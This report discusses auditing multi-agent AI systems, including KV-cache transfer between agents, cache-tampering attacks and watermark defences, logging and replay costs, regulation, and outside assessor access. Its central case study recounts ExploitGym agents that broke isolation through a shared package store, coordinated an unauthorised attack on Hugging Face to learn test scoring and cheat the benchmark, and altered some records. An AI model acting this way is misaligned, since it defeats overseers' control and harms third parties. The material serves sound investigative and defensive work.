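Investigators have to suspect a transfer before they can test for it. One sign is an agent that read a prompt and apparently produced nothing. Fu and colleagues' sender, for instance, read 170 tokens and wrote none, because the software needed only its cache. Another sign is an agent that uses a fact missing from its input, although it could also have got the fact from a stored memory or a file.

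The receiver's own record may look complete. Cache-to-Cache changes the numbers stored for the receiver's tokens without adding positions, so the receiver's input count was also 170, the same as without a transfer. An auditor can find better evidence in the program that runs the agents. LatentMAS, for example, attaches caches through the `past_key_values` setting in Transformers, a widely used library for running models. Programs also use that setting for ordinary caching within one agent, so the auditor has to check where the cache came from.

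### What a replay now needs

Replaying the solver's text is no longer enough, because its cache begins with 2,000 positions that came from other agents' inputs. A replay from that text alone goes wrong in the same way as one that lacks withheld reasoning. The audit suggests that the error won't always be obvious, because a receiver that could have solved the task alone may give much the same answer with or without those positions.

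The operator can make replay possible by saving the senders' tokens and a record of what each agent passed to which others, and in what order. The exact requirements depend on the design.

| Design | What the auditor needs besides the receiver's tokens and weights |
|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues' agents | The sender's full text, including output it never sent, and the position at which its entries begin |
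| LatentMAS | Every earlier agent's tokens, the number of latent steps each took, the conversion matrix and the order of transfers |
| Cache-to-Cache | The sender's tokens and weights, and the trained translator |

Although LatentMAS writes little text, the auditor can rebuild what the solver received by running the planner, critic and refiner again in order. Cheng and colleagues note that these senders draw no random tokens, so the same prompts produce the same caches, apart from rounding. Zou and colleagues prove that a receiver with the attached cache behaves as it would if it had processed the senders' inputs and latent steps itself.

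With Jin and colleagues' design, the auditor has to compute the receiver's system prompt and the sender's text separately and then join the results, because the sender processed its text before the system prompt was attached. If the auditor runs them as one document with the system prompt first, the sender's tokens will attend to the system prompt, which they didn't do originally, and the computed values will differ from the original ones.

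The alternative is to save the cache itself. In the freight example, the refiner's cache contains everything the planner and critic passed on, so one 655 MB file would be enough to replay the solver. The 1,880 tokens behind it would take about 8 kB, and a person could read them. A saved cache is most useful if the software added unrecorded noise to the latent steps, or if the sender was a different model that the auditor can't run.

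Some newer designs would make the cache take much less storage to save. KITE, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration*, passes on only one layer of the cache. The researchers choose the layer that changes the receiver's hidden states least when it replaces the full cache. In their tests, this reduced the data by a factor of 28 to 36, and the agents were more accurate than with LatentMAS. In the 80-layer example, sending one layer would reduce 655 MB to about 8 MB.

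### Altered caches

An attacker can also alter a cache that passes between agents. Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, summarise an attack by Wang and colleagues on LatentMAS. The attacker takes pairs of caches, one from a normal run and one from a run with a malicious prompt, and averages the differences between them. Adding that average to a new cache reproduces the effect of the malicious prompt without its text. A single set of changes retained 92% of its effect on questions that the attacker hadn't used to compute it. The only trace of the attack in a log of the text would be a worse answer.

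As one defence, the sender can attach a code computed from the cache and a secret key, and the receiver can check that code. Beheshti and Xu report that Brito and Baquero tested this method, and that it accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. It doesn't help if an attacker controls the sender, because the sender will then sign a malicious cache with a valid key.

Beheshti and Xu's own method, KVMark, hides a pattern in the cache. It adds small positive and negative amounts to certain numbers, arranged according to a secret key, the agent's role and its input. Altering the cache disturbs the pattern, which a checker with the key looks for. KVMark confirmed all 1,500 genuine transfers in the main test with no false alarms. In another test, it identified all 17 attacked layers and none of the other 19. It also rejected 99.8% of old caches that an attacker reused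 with a new question. The pattern did not significantly affect accuracy.

An agent with its own key could still put a valid pattern on a corrupted cache, a problem Beheshti and Xu say they have only partly addressed. Both methods also check only where a cache came from and whether anyone changed it. If the planner favoured Northline because of the email, its cache would pass both checks.

These safeguards affect replay. A recomputed cache will usually differ from the original in its last digits, so it won't match a code computed from the original. A saved copy should match. If the operator used KVMark, the auditor has to add the same pattern before comparing the numbers. KVMark also flags rounding the cache to a smaller number format as tampering, so an operator who compresses caches before storing them should run the check first.

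### Private input in a transferred cache

Fu and colleagues suggest that agents could protect privacy by exchanging caches, since they would share no explicit text. The other experiments give little reason to rely on this. LatentMAS delivered an invented word to the receiver every time, and Chen and colleagues' receivers answered questions they had never seen as text. If one agent reads a medical record and passes its cache to another, the second agent may be able to use or repeat what the record says.

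Asif and colleagues have proposed LCGuard, a filter that learns to transform a cache before the agent sends it, so that an adversary can reconstruct less of the sender's private input. An operator who uses the filter should keep a copy of the filter for replay, because the receiver worked from the transformed cache. Saved caches need the same protection as the text they were computed from.

### Research systems and products

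Most public knowledge of latent communication comes from research. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys eighteen methods described in papers and preprints up to July 2026. LatentMAS, Cache-to-Cache and the translator by Chen and colleagues were all tested on open-weight models with at most 14 billion parameters, mostly using benchmark questions rather than long tasks with tools.

Latent communication requires software with direct access to the internal numbers of both models. A company that builds agents on someone else's API generally doesn't have this access, so its agents have to exchange text or other readable data. A company that runs open-weight models on its own machines could use latent communication today, and so could a provider whose product uses several agents internally. We can't tell from the published research whether any provider does. Liu recommends text where people need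 to oversee the agents or different organisations need to work together, and considers caches better suited to intermediate steps that users don't see. An investigator is also least likely to be able to reconstruct those steps from a customer's log.

Commercial services widely reuse caches to save computation, as OpenAI does with its prompt cache. Liu treats this as separate from passing state between agents. When a server reuses the cache for text already in an agent's prompt, the agent gets no information beyond what the prompt contains. An investigator should therefore ask the provider whether any agent receives keys, values or hidden states computed from text outside its own input, not only whether the product shares caches.

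## Explaining a group of agents from its records

When agents pass caches to one another, as the freight company's four did, their message log can be empty. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 wrote to one another in text, and investigators could match most of the messages they traced with the raw reasoning of the agent that wrote them. The incident is therefore a good test of how far records of individual agents can explain what a group did.

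### How the group formed

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but they all used the same store of software packages. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task realised that it could create folders in the store and that other agents could read the folders' names. It used a folder name to ask for help, and others soon answered in the same way.

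By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

### What the investigators had

Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from two sets of records. One was OpenAI's 20 July copy of the folder names. About 1.2 million of the names began with "zz", a prefix the agents used to put their messages at the top of a reverse-alphabetical list. Most were fragments of files, since an agent had to split a file across hundreds or thousands of names. The investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages, and think a few thousand more remain among the entries they couldn't classify.

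The other was the set of about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Three people could not read it all in six days, so they had other Sol agents search it, using about $400,000 of computing credit. These assistants made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. The records were complete enough to study and mostly in words, but people read only samples of them, and much of the published history is based on what a model selected and summarised.

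Readers of the published reports have less evidence than the investigators had. OpenAI allowed the investigators to quote only thirty extracts of reasoning verbatim, so they paraphrased the others. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's own report for quoting almost none.

### Tracing one hundred messages

To find out how much of the group's activity the transcripts covered, Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled 100 messages posted between 7 and 13 July. For each message, an assistant searched every transcript for the action that posted it.

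| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action | 93 |
| Found the agent, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a reset had erased that stretch of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action | 1 |
| Found an agent whose script probably posted the message, but not when | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

These figures add up to 101. The investigators elsewhere count six messages with a known agent and no known action, but the table lists seven, so they may have counted one message twice.

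They estimated from the test that the agents in their set wrote "well over 95%" of what appeared on the board, but that the transcripts contain only "a bit over 90%" of that activity, because many have gaps. The sample was only 100 messages, so if 93 of them were traced, the true share could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. A separate calculation suggested that resets had erased 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board, which is consistent with the sample.

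The test had already shown that an earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in, was incomplete. The investigators could trace only 3 of 15 messages about the attack to an agent in that set. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. It then supplied every transcript it could find that mentioned the board.

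Before that, with most of the transcripts missing, Wijk and colleagues had mistaken "PHASEONE", one of the most common names in the messages, for a stage in a joint project. The fuller set showed that the name belonged to two agents, the one that started the board and a successor that gave hundreds of assignments to others.

The test can miss agents that rarely post, because agents that post often are more likely to appear in the sample. Suppose the set lacked 60 agents that had posted five messages each. Their 300 messages would make up less than 0.5% of the total, and a sample of 100 messages would probably include none of them. To find agents that posted little but were important, such as one that posted a stolen password, an investigator should also trace the messages that mattered most.

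### What was missing

Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. Some ended too early. In others, a reset had returned both the agent and its transcript to an earlier point, but the agent's posts stayed on the board. One agent found messages there that it had written but didn't remember. The lost activity affected its later behaviour only through what it could reread, but nobody can now find the reasoning behind those messages.

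The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which investigators need to establish who influenced whom. Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, for example by running a command that printed the date, and estimated the rest by assuming the steps in between were evenly spaced. They checked the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the errors are probably larger where an agent went a long time without seeing a clock.

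Besides the main board, agents left messages in other parts of the package store, but OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of what they exchanged through the store. They shared some files through outside services and Hugging Face itself. Searches of the transcripts suggested that these other channels carried a small minority of the traffic, but the investigators had no complete copy of them.

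Agents had altered records in about 7% of the transcripts, though only on a small scale as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its own graders and monitors use.

### No access to the main model

The investigators could not question the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had locked down the weights of that family of models by 23 July and stopped all use of the model on 25 July, a few days before the investigators arrived. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the model either. The investigators had access to Sol, but it accounted for only about one agent in twenty.

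Their report doesn't mention access to activations. OpenAI kept the weights in restricted storage, so it may still be able to recompute some activations by replaying the transcripts, at least up to the first gap in each one.

According to The Decoder, METR had asked beforehand for access to the models, interviews with staff and searches of the training data for similar behaviour. The investigators spoke to nine researchers, but how the behaviour arose in training was outside their remit. They could establish in detail what the agents did and wrote, but they couldn't change one message to see whether an agent would have acted differently.

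### Members' messages and members' states

Methodological individualism is the view that we should explain what a group does through its members, including what they believe and want and how they affect one another. Methodological holists think some explanations have to refer to the group itself. According to the philosopher Van Bouwel, the dispute was especially lively around 1900, in the 1950s, and in the 1980s and 1990s. He also finds that people have meant many different things by individualism.

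For AI agents, it helps to separate two individualist claims. The message claim is that a complete record of the members' messages to one another is enough to explain what the group did. The state claim is that the members' full states and their shared surroundings are together enough to explain it. A member's full state consists of its weights and its effective state, including any reasoning it did not share.

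The Hugging Face records are evidence against the message claim. The board's first request for help was `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`, which an outsider would struggle to interpret. Agents often understood such messages at once, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, much of a message's meaning depended on the reader's weights and task and was never written on the board.

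The agents' reasoning also showed their motives more clearly than their actions did. News reports described an attempt to steal solutions to the test. An assistant classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that 97 wanted information about how the test was scored. It judged this to be the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or other agents' transcripts to be the main motive for about 30. The news reports were incomplete rather than wrong, since 89 of the agents showed some interest in solutions. The investigators didn't check these labels closely, but nobody could have worked out the proportions from a list of break-ins.

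An individualist can accept all of this, because withheld reasoning and activations are states of individual agents. A message log that omits them is incomplete, but the omission is no evidence that the group has a further property.

The state claim can be put more exactly. Let xᵢ be the effective state of agent *i*, and let *e* be the state of everything the agents share, such as the package store. Then

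(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, e)

together with the weights and whatever arrives from outside, fixes the probabilities of everything the agents do next. Since a standard model's effective state follows from its tokens, a gapless set of transcripts with raw reasoning, plus the weights and a history of the store, would contain everything the state claim requires. The investigators had perhaps nine-tenths of the agents' text and, for the main model, none of the weights.

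### Where one member ends

Explaining a group through its members assumes that we can tell the members apart, which is harder when they share caches. The freight company's planner computed cache entries from the email. Those entries were at first part of the planner's state, but they were part of the solver's state when the solver chose Northline.

Counting them twice doesn't affect the claim about state, because the states of all four agents together contain the same information wherever we draw the boundaries between agents. But it can make statements about a single agent misleading. For example, "The solver never read the email" is true of the solver's text but gives the wrong impression of its state. If several agents read from and added to one cache throughout a task, it might be more accurate to treat them as parts of one agent than as separate members.

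No cache sharing of this kind appears in the accounts of the Hugging Face incident, but the agents were still hard to count. About 95% of them had the same weights, so one could say that a single model did nearly everything. The agent that started the board gave its notes to a newer agent with the same task, which called it "my predecessor". Another agent accidentally posted a message under someone else's name, and some agents then began signing messages cryptographically to prove who wrote them. Wijk and colleagues weren't sure that each name belonged to one agent until they had the larger set of transcripts.

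It makes sense to count each run, from the first prompt to the last token, as a separate member of the group, even when runs share a name or weights. Two runs of one model have different effective states as soon as they read different text, and they can then act differently. A shared name or shared weights may still explain why two runs behaved alike.

### A group decision that most members reject

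Even when the records include every member's state, it can be a mistake to look for the group's decision in its members' opinions of that decision. Suppose three agents must decide whether to replace a missing file that belongs to a fourth. They agree to replace it if the backup is good and the owner cannot be reached.

| Agent | Is the backup good? | Is the owner out of reach? | Replace the file? |
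|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the agents vote on the two conditions separately, both pass and they replace the file, although two of the three think they shouldn't. If they vote directly on whether to replace it, they keep the file. An investigator who knew only what each agent thought about replacing the file couldn't explain the first outcome.

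Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem is general. No voting rule can accept every consistent combination of opinions, treat all members alike, treat all questions alike and still always give the group a complete and consistent set of opinions. In *Group Agency* (2011), they conclude that a group's view on one question may depend on its members' views on several others, but not that anything mysterious has been added. In the example, the agents' opinions on both conditions and the voting rule fully determine the group's decision. The result counts against a crude individualism that explains each group decision by a majority of members who favoured it, but it doesn't contradict the state claim.

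### When it doesn't matter which members acted

List and Spiekermann (2013) make a stronger case for group-level explanation in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*. They accept that political events result from what individuals think and do, but argue that a description of the individuals can miss what matters for an explanation. They think we need a group-level explanation when a regularity would survive changes in the underlying facts about individuals.

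The spread of the attack may be an example. In the early hours of 11 July, an agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. Participation among the agents on the board then rose from about 20% to over 90%. By that afternoon, roughly 60% of the board's traffic concerned the attack. An agent arriving at that point would have found hundreds of others working on one project. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope but that its own task was impossible, and added, "peers doing it. We should continue."

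Suppose new arrivals would have joined the attack no matter which agents had written those messages, as long as the number of agents was the same. Then "most of the board was working on the attack" is a better explanation of why they joined than a list of the messages each one read. The list would be accurate, but it would hide that fact among hundreds of details that made no difference.

Whether that supposition is true depends on what would have happened in other circumstances, and the lack of access to the model is most limiting here. The records contain something close to a natural experiment. Early on 12 July, all eleven agents that an assistant had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators stopped running, and activity fell sharply. If their absence caused the fall, it mattered a great deal which agents were present. But a large share of the other agents stopped too, so the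 fall could simply reflect smaller numbers. To test which explanation is right, someone would have to rerun part of the incident, removing the coordinators in some runs and an equal number of ordinary agents in others.

Another problem with the robustness standard is that several group-level descriptions may meet it. "Most of the board", "about 60% of the traffic" and "hundreds of agents" might all pass, since each would survive a change in who took part. We would then know that the participants' names don't matter, but not which description is right.

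### The individualist reply

An individualist can accept that it doesn't matter which particular agents took part and still explain the regularity through members. In 1957, J. W. N. Watkins accepted explanations of one large-scale fact by another, such as inflation by full employment, but called them half-way explanations. A "rock-bottom" explanation would derive the fact from people's dispositions, beliefs, resources and relations with one another. For the attack, such an explanation might be that almost any agent of this kind, with an impossible task and plenty of time, will join a promising project when it sees many others doing so. Because this is a claim about members in general, it explains why one set of participants would have done as well as another.

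The reply is stronger for these agents than it usually is for people, because most of them shared the same weights. OpenAI's investigation also supports it. No model had ever solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, which would have given many members of the group the same habit before they met.

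This explains well why message boards kept appearing. Agents built one in the package store in May, and another within days of OpenAI wiping the store on 6 July. Hours after that second board appeared, another agent started the main board without knowing about it. If many members share a disposition to build boards, and their surroundings allow it, boards would keep appearing whoever posted first. But investigators have also reported improvised boards among other companies' agents, which complicates the explanation. The habit can't be peculiar to one model's weights, though different companies may well train similar habits into their models.

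Holists can answer that a statement about how agents respond to "many others" reintroduces the group. The sociologist Steven Lukes made a similar objection in 1968: many descriptions of individuals, such as "cashing a cheque", already presuppose social institutions. Agents on the board wrote "HOLD" to make others wait and "VETO" to stop a plan, and neither word would have worked without a shared convention. Individualists usually reply that a convention consists of what members expect of one another. Lukes, Bulle and Di Iorio discuss whether individualism has to be naively reductive in *Methodological Individualism, Naive Reductionism and Social Facts*. Individualists who count members' expectations and relations among the facts about members hold a position that is much harder to refute than one that considers each member alone, but they also concede much of what holists wanted.

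The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* distinguishes two claims that holists may make. The first is that we can't do without group-level explanations, and the second is that such explanations sometimes need no account of the individuals in the group. The spread of the attack gives some support to the first claim. The mistake over PHASEONE is a reason for caution about the second, because the investigators' group-level explanation was wrong until they could check it against individual transcripts.

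### "The board" and "the collective"

Wijk and colleagues often use group-level terms, writing for instance that the "board" achieved things that even a long-running agent probably couldn't have achieved alone. In one case, an agent agreed to leave a script running that would post details of the scoring process after the agent had submitted its work. An agent stops when it submits, so it could never have read the result, but the others could. We can replace "the board" here with a named agent, the half-dozen that helped it and those that read its message. No single agent could have done it, but the members and their connections still explain how it happened. The investigators add that they would need further experiments to say how hard some of the other achievements were.

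Substituting a group-level term for individual agents' actions matters more when the term suggests agreement. One agent had found a way to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent or a veto. A single agent objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. "The board rejected the plan" would be a fair summary only if it was clear that one objection was enough. In another case, an agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, received none and went ahead. It would be wrong to say that the board approved, since few agents can have seen the request.

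Some uses of "the collective" can't be replaced, because the agents used the term themselves. One agent, considering an experiment likely to ruin its own task, reasoned, "We should obey collective." Replacing the word with a list of 1,200 agents would misrepresent that thought, since the agent had no such list in mind. An individualist can accept the word in the explanation as part of what a member believed, whether or not there was a collective that could give orders.

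OpenAI's report goes further by treating the group as the attacker. It calls the incident the first known case of "an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization" and says the collective "successfully completed its objectives". This view may be useful to a security team defending against many agents at once, because the team needs to anticipate what they can do together. But it obscures too much as an explanation of this incident. The agents had different tasks and mixed motives, and most of them were looking for a general way to cheat the test, which they still hadn't found by 13 July. "Its objectives" could mean breaking in, which the agents did, or the purpose of the break-in, which they didn't achieve.

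## Deciding what to record

The Hugging Face investigators had only what OpenAI's systems had happened to save. An operator can avoid gaps like the ones they found by deciding beforehand what to keep. Text costs almost nothing to store, but saving every activation on a busy service could cost millions of dollars a month. For most models, an operator who keeps the right text can recompute the activations later.

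### Six levels of recording

Suppose the freight agent uses the 80-layer open-weight model from the earlier examples, and one long run comes to 100,000 tokens. The model read 50,000 of these as instructions, messages and tool results. It generated 10,000 as answers and tool calls and 40,000 as reasoning. Each row of the table adds to the rows above it.

| What the operator saves | Added size | What an investigator can now ask |
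|---|---|---|
| Messages and tool results | 0.24 MB | What did the agent read, and what did it do? |
| Exact tokens, model version and settings | 0.24 MB | What input did the model actually receive, and which model was it? |
| Raw reasoning, as text and tokens | 0.32 MB | What reasons did the model write down before it acted? |
| Probabilities of the chosen tokens and the 20 likeliest at each step | 8.2 MB | How close did the agent come to doing something else? |
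| One layer's activations for every token | 1.6 GB | Did the model register something it never wrote, if nobody can run the model any more? |
| The full KV cache | 32.8 GB | What would the agent have done next, from exactly the state it was in? |

Every action in the messages needs a timestamp, which the Hugging Face transcripts lacked. The software should also save the messages where a reset won't erase them and the agent can't edit them.

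The settings should include anything that affects the computation without appearing in the text, such as the temperature, the number format, the loop count of a looped model and the points where the software trimmed the history. These settings take up a few kilobytes. Even with them, a replay without the raw reasoning stops matching the original run soon after the first prompt, so the items in the first three rows should be recorded together.

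Token probabilities can save an auditor from looking for a strong reason where there wasn't one. If the agent began arguing for Northline at a point where a cheaper company was almost as likely to come next, chance may have decided the booking. That point may come thousands of tokens before the booking. By the time the agent makes the booking, "Northline" could have a probability close to one. The auditor can also compare the recorded probabilities with those from a replay.

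If the operator uses a standard model and keeps its weights, a replay can recover the information in the last two rows, apart from small differences in rounding.

### Storing everything or storing enough to replay

To replay the run and check the result, an auditor needs the first three rows and the probabilities of the 50,000 tokens the model chose. At four bytes each, those probabilities take 0.2 MB, bringing the total to about 1 MB.

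Storing "everything" takes far more space. The model passes a list of 8,192 numbers from layer to layer for each token. At two bytes per number, the lists for all 80 layers take

100,000 × 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 131 GB

The KV cache adds 32.8 GB. Storing the probability of every token at each of the 50,000 steps adds another 12.8 GB if the vocabulary has 128,000 entries. The total is about 177 GB, or 177,000 times the size of the replay package, and does not include numbers computed inside each layer.

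Suppose storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month, and a replay takes one minute on hardware that rents for $30 an hour. Keeping everything from this run for six months would cost about $21. A replay would cost 50 cents, so storing everything would be cheaper only if the operator expected to replay the run more than 42 times. Even then, it would make more sense to replay the run once, when the investigation starts, and save the activations.

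A company that does 10,000 such runs a day and keeps each for 180 days would hold 1.8 million of them. Storing the replay packages would cost about $36 a month, compared with about $6.4 million a month for full copies. If the company investigated one run in a thousand, replays would add about $5 a day.

An operator who knows what to look for can run a probe while the agent works and save only its output for each token. For this run, that takes 0.4 MB instead of the 1.6 GB for one layer's activations. Nobody can use the saved outputs to look for something else later, but they remain readable after the model is no longer available.

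### When only a saved copy will do

A replay can't recover unsaved random noise in latent steps, or a cache from another company's model if the operator can't run that model. The operator has to save such a cache as it arrived. For the noise, the operator only needs to save the seed, which is a few bytes, and the software that produced the noise.

Models that adjust their own weights as they work are harder to record. The operator can save the adjustments, or save everything that led to them and redo the adjustments in order.

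Saving the full cache is reasonable for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, because a replay may not match exactly and the long-range cache for this run would take only 89 MB. The company with 1.8 million stored runs could keep all of these caches for about $3,200 a month.

A saved cache isn't much use without the model's weights, so an operator who expects to lose access to a model should run any probes or other tools before then and save the results.

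Customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can't save activations or readable raw reasoning, but they can keep the encrypted reasoning blocks, the token counts, the exact model name and every field that reports a change to the history. These take little space, and an investigator can't recover them once the logging software discards them.

### What logging standards capture

OpenTelemetry's conventions cover the first row of the table well if the operator turns on the optional fields. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 replaced separate events for each message with three fields, which hold the system instructions, the input messages and the output messages.

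OpenTelemetry defines the input field as the chat history provided to the model, so each request's record repeats the earlier conversation. If the freight run took 50 requests of steadily growing length, the records would take up 6 MB, about 25 times the 0.24 MB needed for the final history alone. The repetition is worth the space because comparing two successive records shows what the application removed in between. The comparison won't show anything the provider removed after receiving the request.

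The OpenTelemetry standard covers less of the lower rows. It includes settings such as temperature and the seed, but records messages as text, not as token numbers. It also defines counts of reasoning tokens and of tokens read from or written to a provider's cache. However, an application can't log reasoning text that it never receives, and the standard has no field for activations or the contents of a cache.

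Operators can store message text separately from the rest of the record. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* describes an optional event that holds the chat history and request settings independently of the main trace. An operator could then let engineers see how long each request took but allow only a few people to read what users wrote.

OpenTelemetry still marks its conventions for model calls as in development, so the same information may appear under different names in logs from different years.

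### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can trace how a system worked and identify risks. It lists what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. For other systems, "events" could mean every message and tool call, or much less, and the article doesn't mention reasoning or internal state.

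Under Article 26(6), organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. They don't control reasoning that a provider withholds.

These duties don't apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's account of the proposed amendment to the Act, lists record-keeping under Article 12 among the duties the amendment would delay. The EU has since adopted it. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The original date was 2 August 2026. An agent that books freight would probably not count as high-risk.

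Ben, writing for the software vendor Grepture, advises companies not to delay log retention. An operator that first turns on six-month retention in December 2027 will have no earlier logs to give a regulator.

The two American laws require companies that develop the largest models to report critical safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

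A report under SB 53 needs the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies and a short, plain description, but not logs. Under the law, critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Raw reasoning would often be the best evidence of such deception, but neither American law, nor Article 12, expressly requires anyone to keep it, or to keep activations or caches.

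### Who may see withheld records

Some AI companies have agreed to give outsiders some access to raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing assessors into their companies.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six METR researchers have company laptops,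 office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and lists four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of models.

| Assessor and company | What the assessor may examine | An important limit |
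|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, much as Anthropic's risk teams can | Anthropic can redact some categories, including model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records | The first assessment covers one training run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and flagged behaviour | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
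| Transluce at OpenAI | Raw reasoning from a handful of models, and many past transcripts | It can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is the work most relevant to missing reasoning. It says that a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI studying four questions, including whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable. According to Apollo's terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may redact confidential evidence but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

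Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, that includes at least one model OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The full findings, including those about internal models, go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce isn't taking payment, and it says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

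That matters because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She says conversations with staff help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to people OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

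The objection has some force for anyone investigating missing records, because a transcript may contain no sign that the software dropped part of an agent's history, while an engineer might mention it in passing.

Even close access doesn't give the public much evidence to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely and list which important evidence it couldn't discuss. When a UK parliamentary committee asked for the full version, Anthropic refused on 4 December. The company's reply, White's *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026),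 the committee's chair, answered the same day that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but not to keep it from the committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

These arrangements are for assessing a company's models and safety work, so an auditor who can't explain a particular log still has to ask the provider for help.

### Asking companies to report opaque reasoning

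Investigators could better judge a closed model's log if they knew how much reasoning the model can do without writing it down. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report this regularly and let outsiders check it.

The main figure would be opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation between readable points. Companies would report the range of depths across their "near-frontier" models, meaning every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. This includes prototypes that never leave the company. Redwood wants them included because a company can abandon a design more easily while it is still a prototype, and because outside researchers need time to study a new design before it spreads.

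Companies could do this without revealing their architectures by giving each depth as a multiple of a well-known open model's, with both calculated by the same published method. The outside checkers wouldn't have to see the design either. Redwood thinks interviews with employees, and a way for employees to report a false figure to the checkers, could be enough.

Depth is a poor measure of what agents pass to one another, because sharing part of a KV cache may add very little depth while allowing a lot of unreadable communication. Redwood therefore also wants companies to disclose whether their agents communicate in activations, keep shared memories as activations, or receive parts of one another's caches.

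Alongside or instead of measuring depth, companies could measure what models can do without writing out their reasoning. If a new design improved that ability much more, relative to the model's overall improvement, than past designs typically did, it would probably be moving reasoning out of the text.

Under the proposal, companies would also publish their evidence on how well people can monitor their models and let outside experts see the unredacted results, perhaps every six months. Each company would adopt a public policy on how it trades performance against monitorability and disclose roughly how much computing power and how many researchers it devotes to designs that might reduce monitorability.

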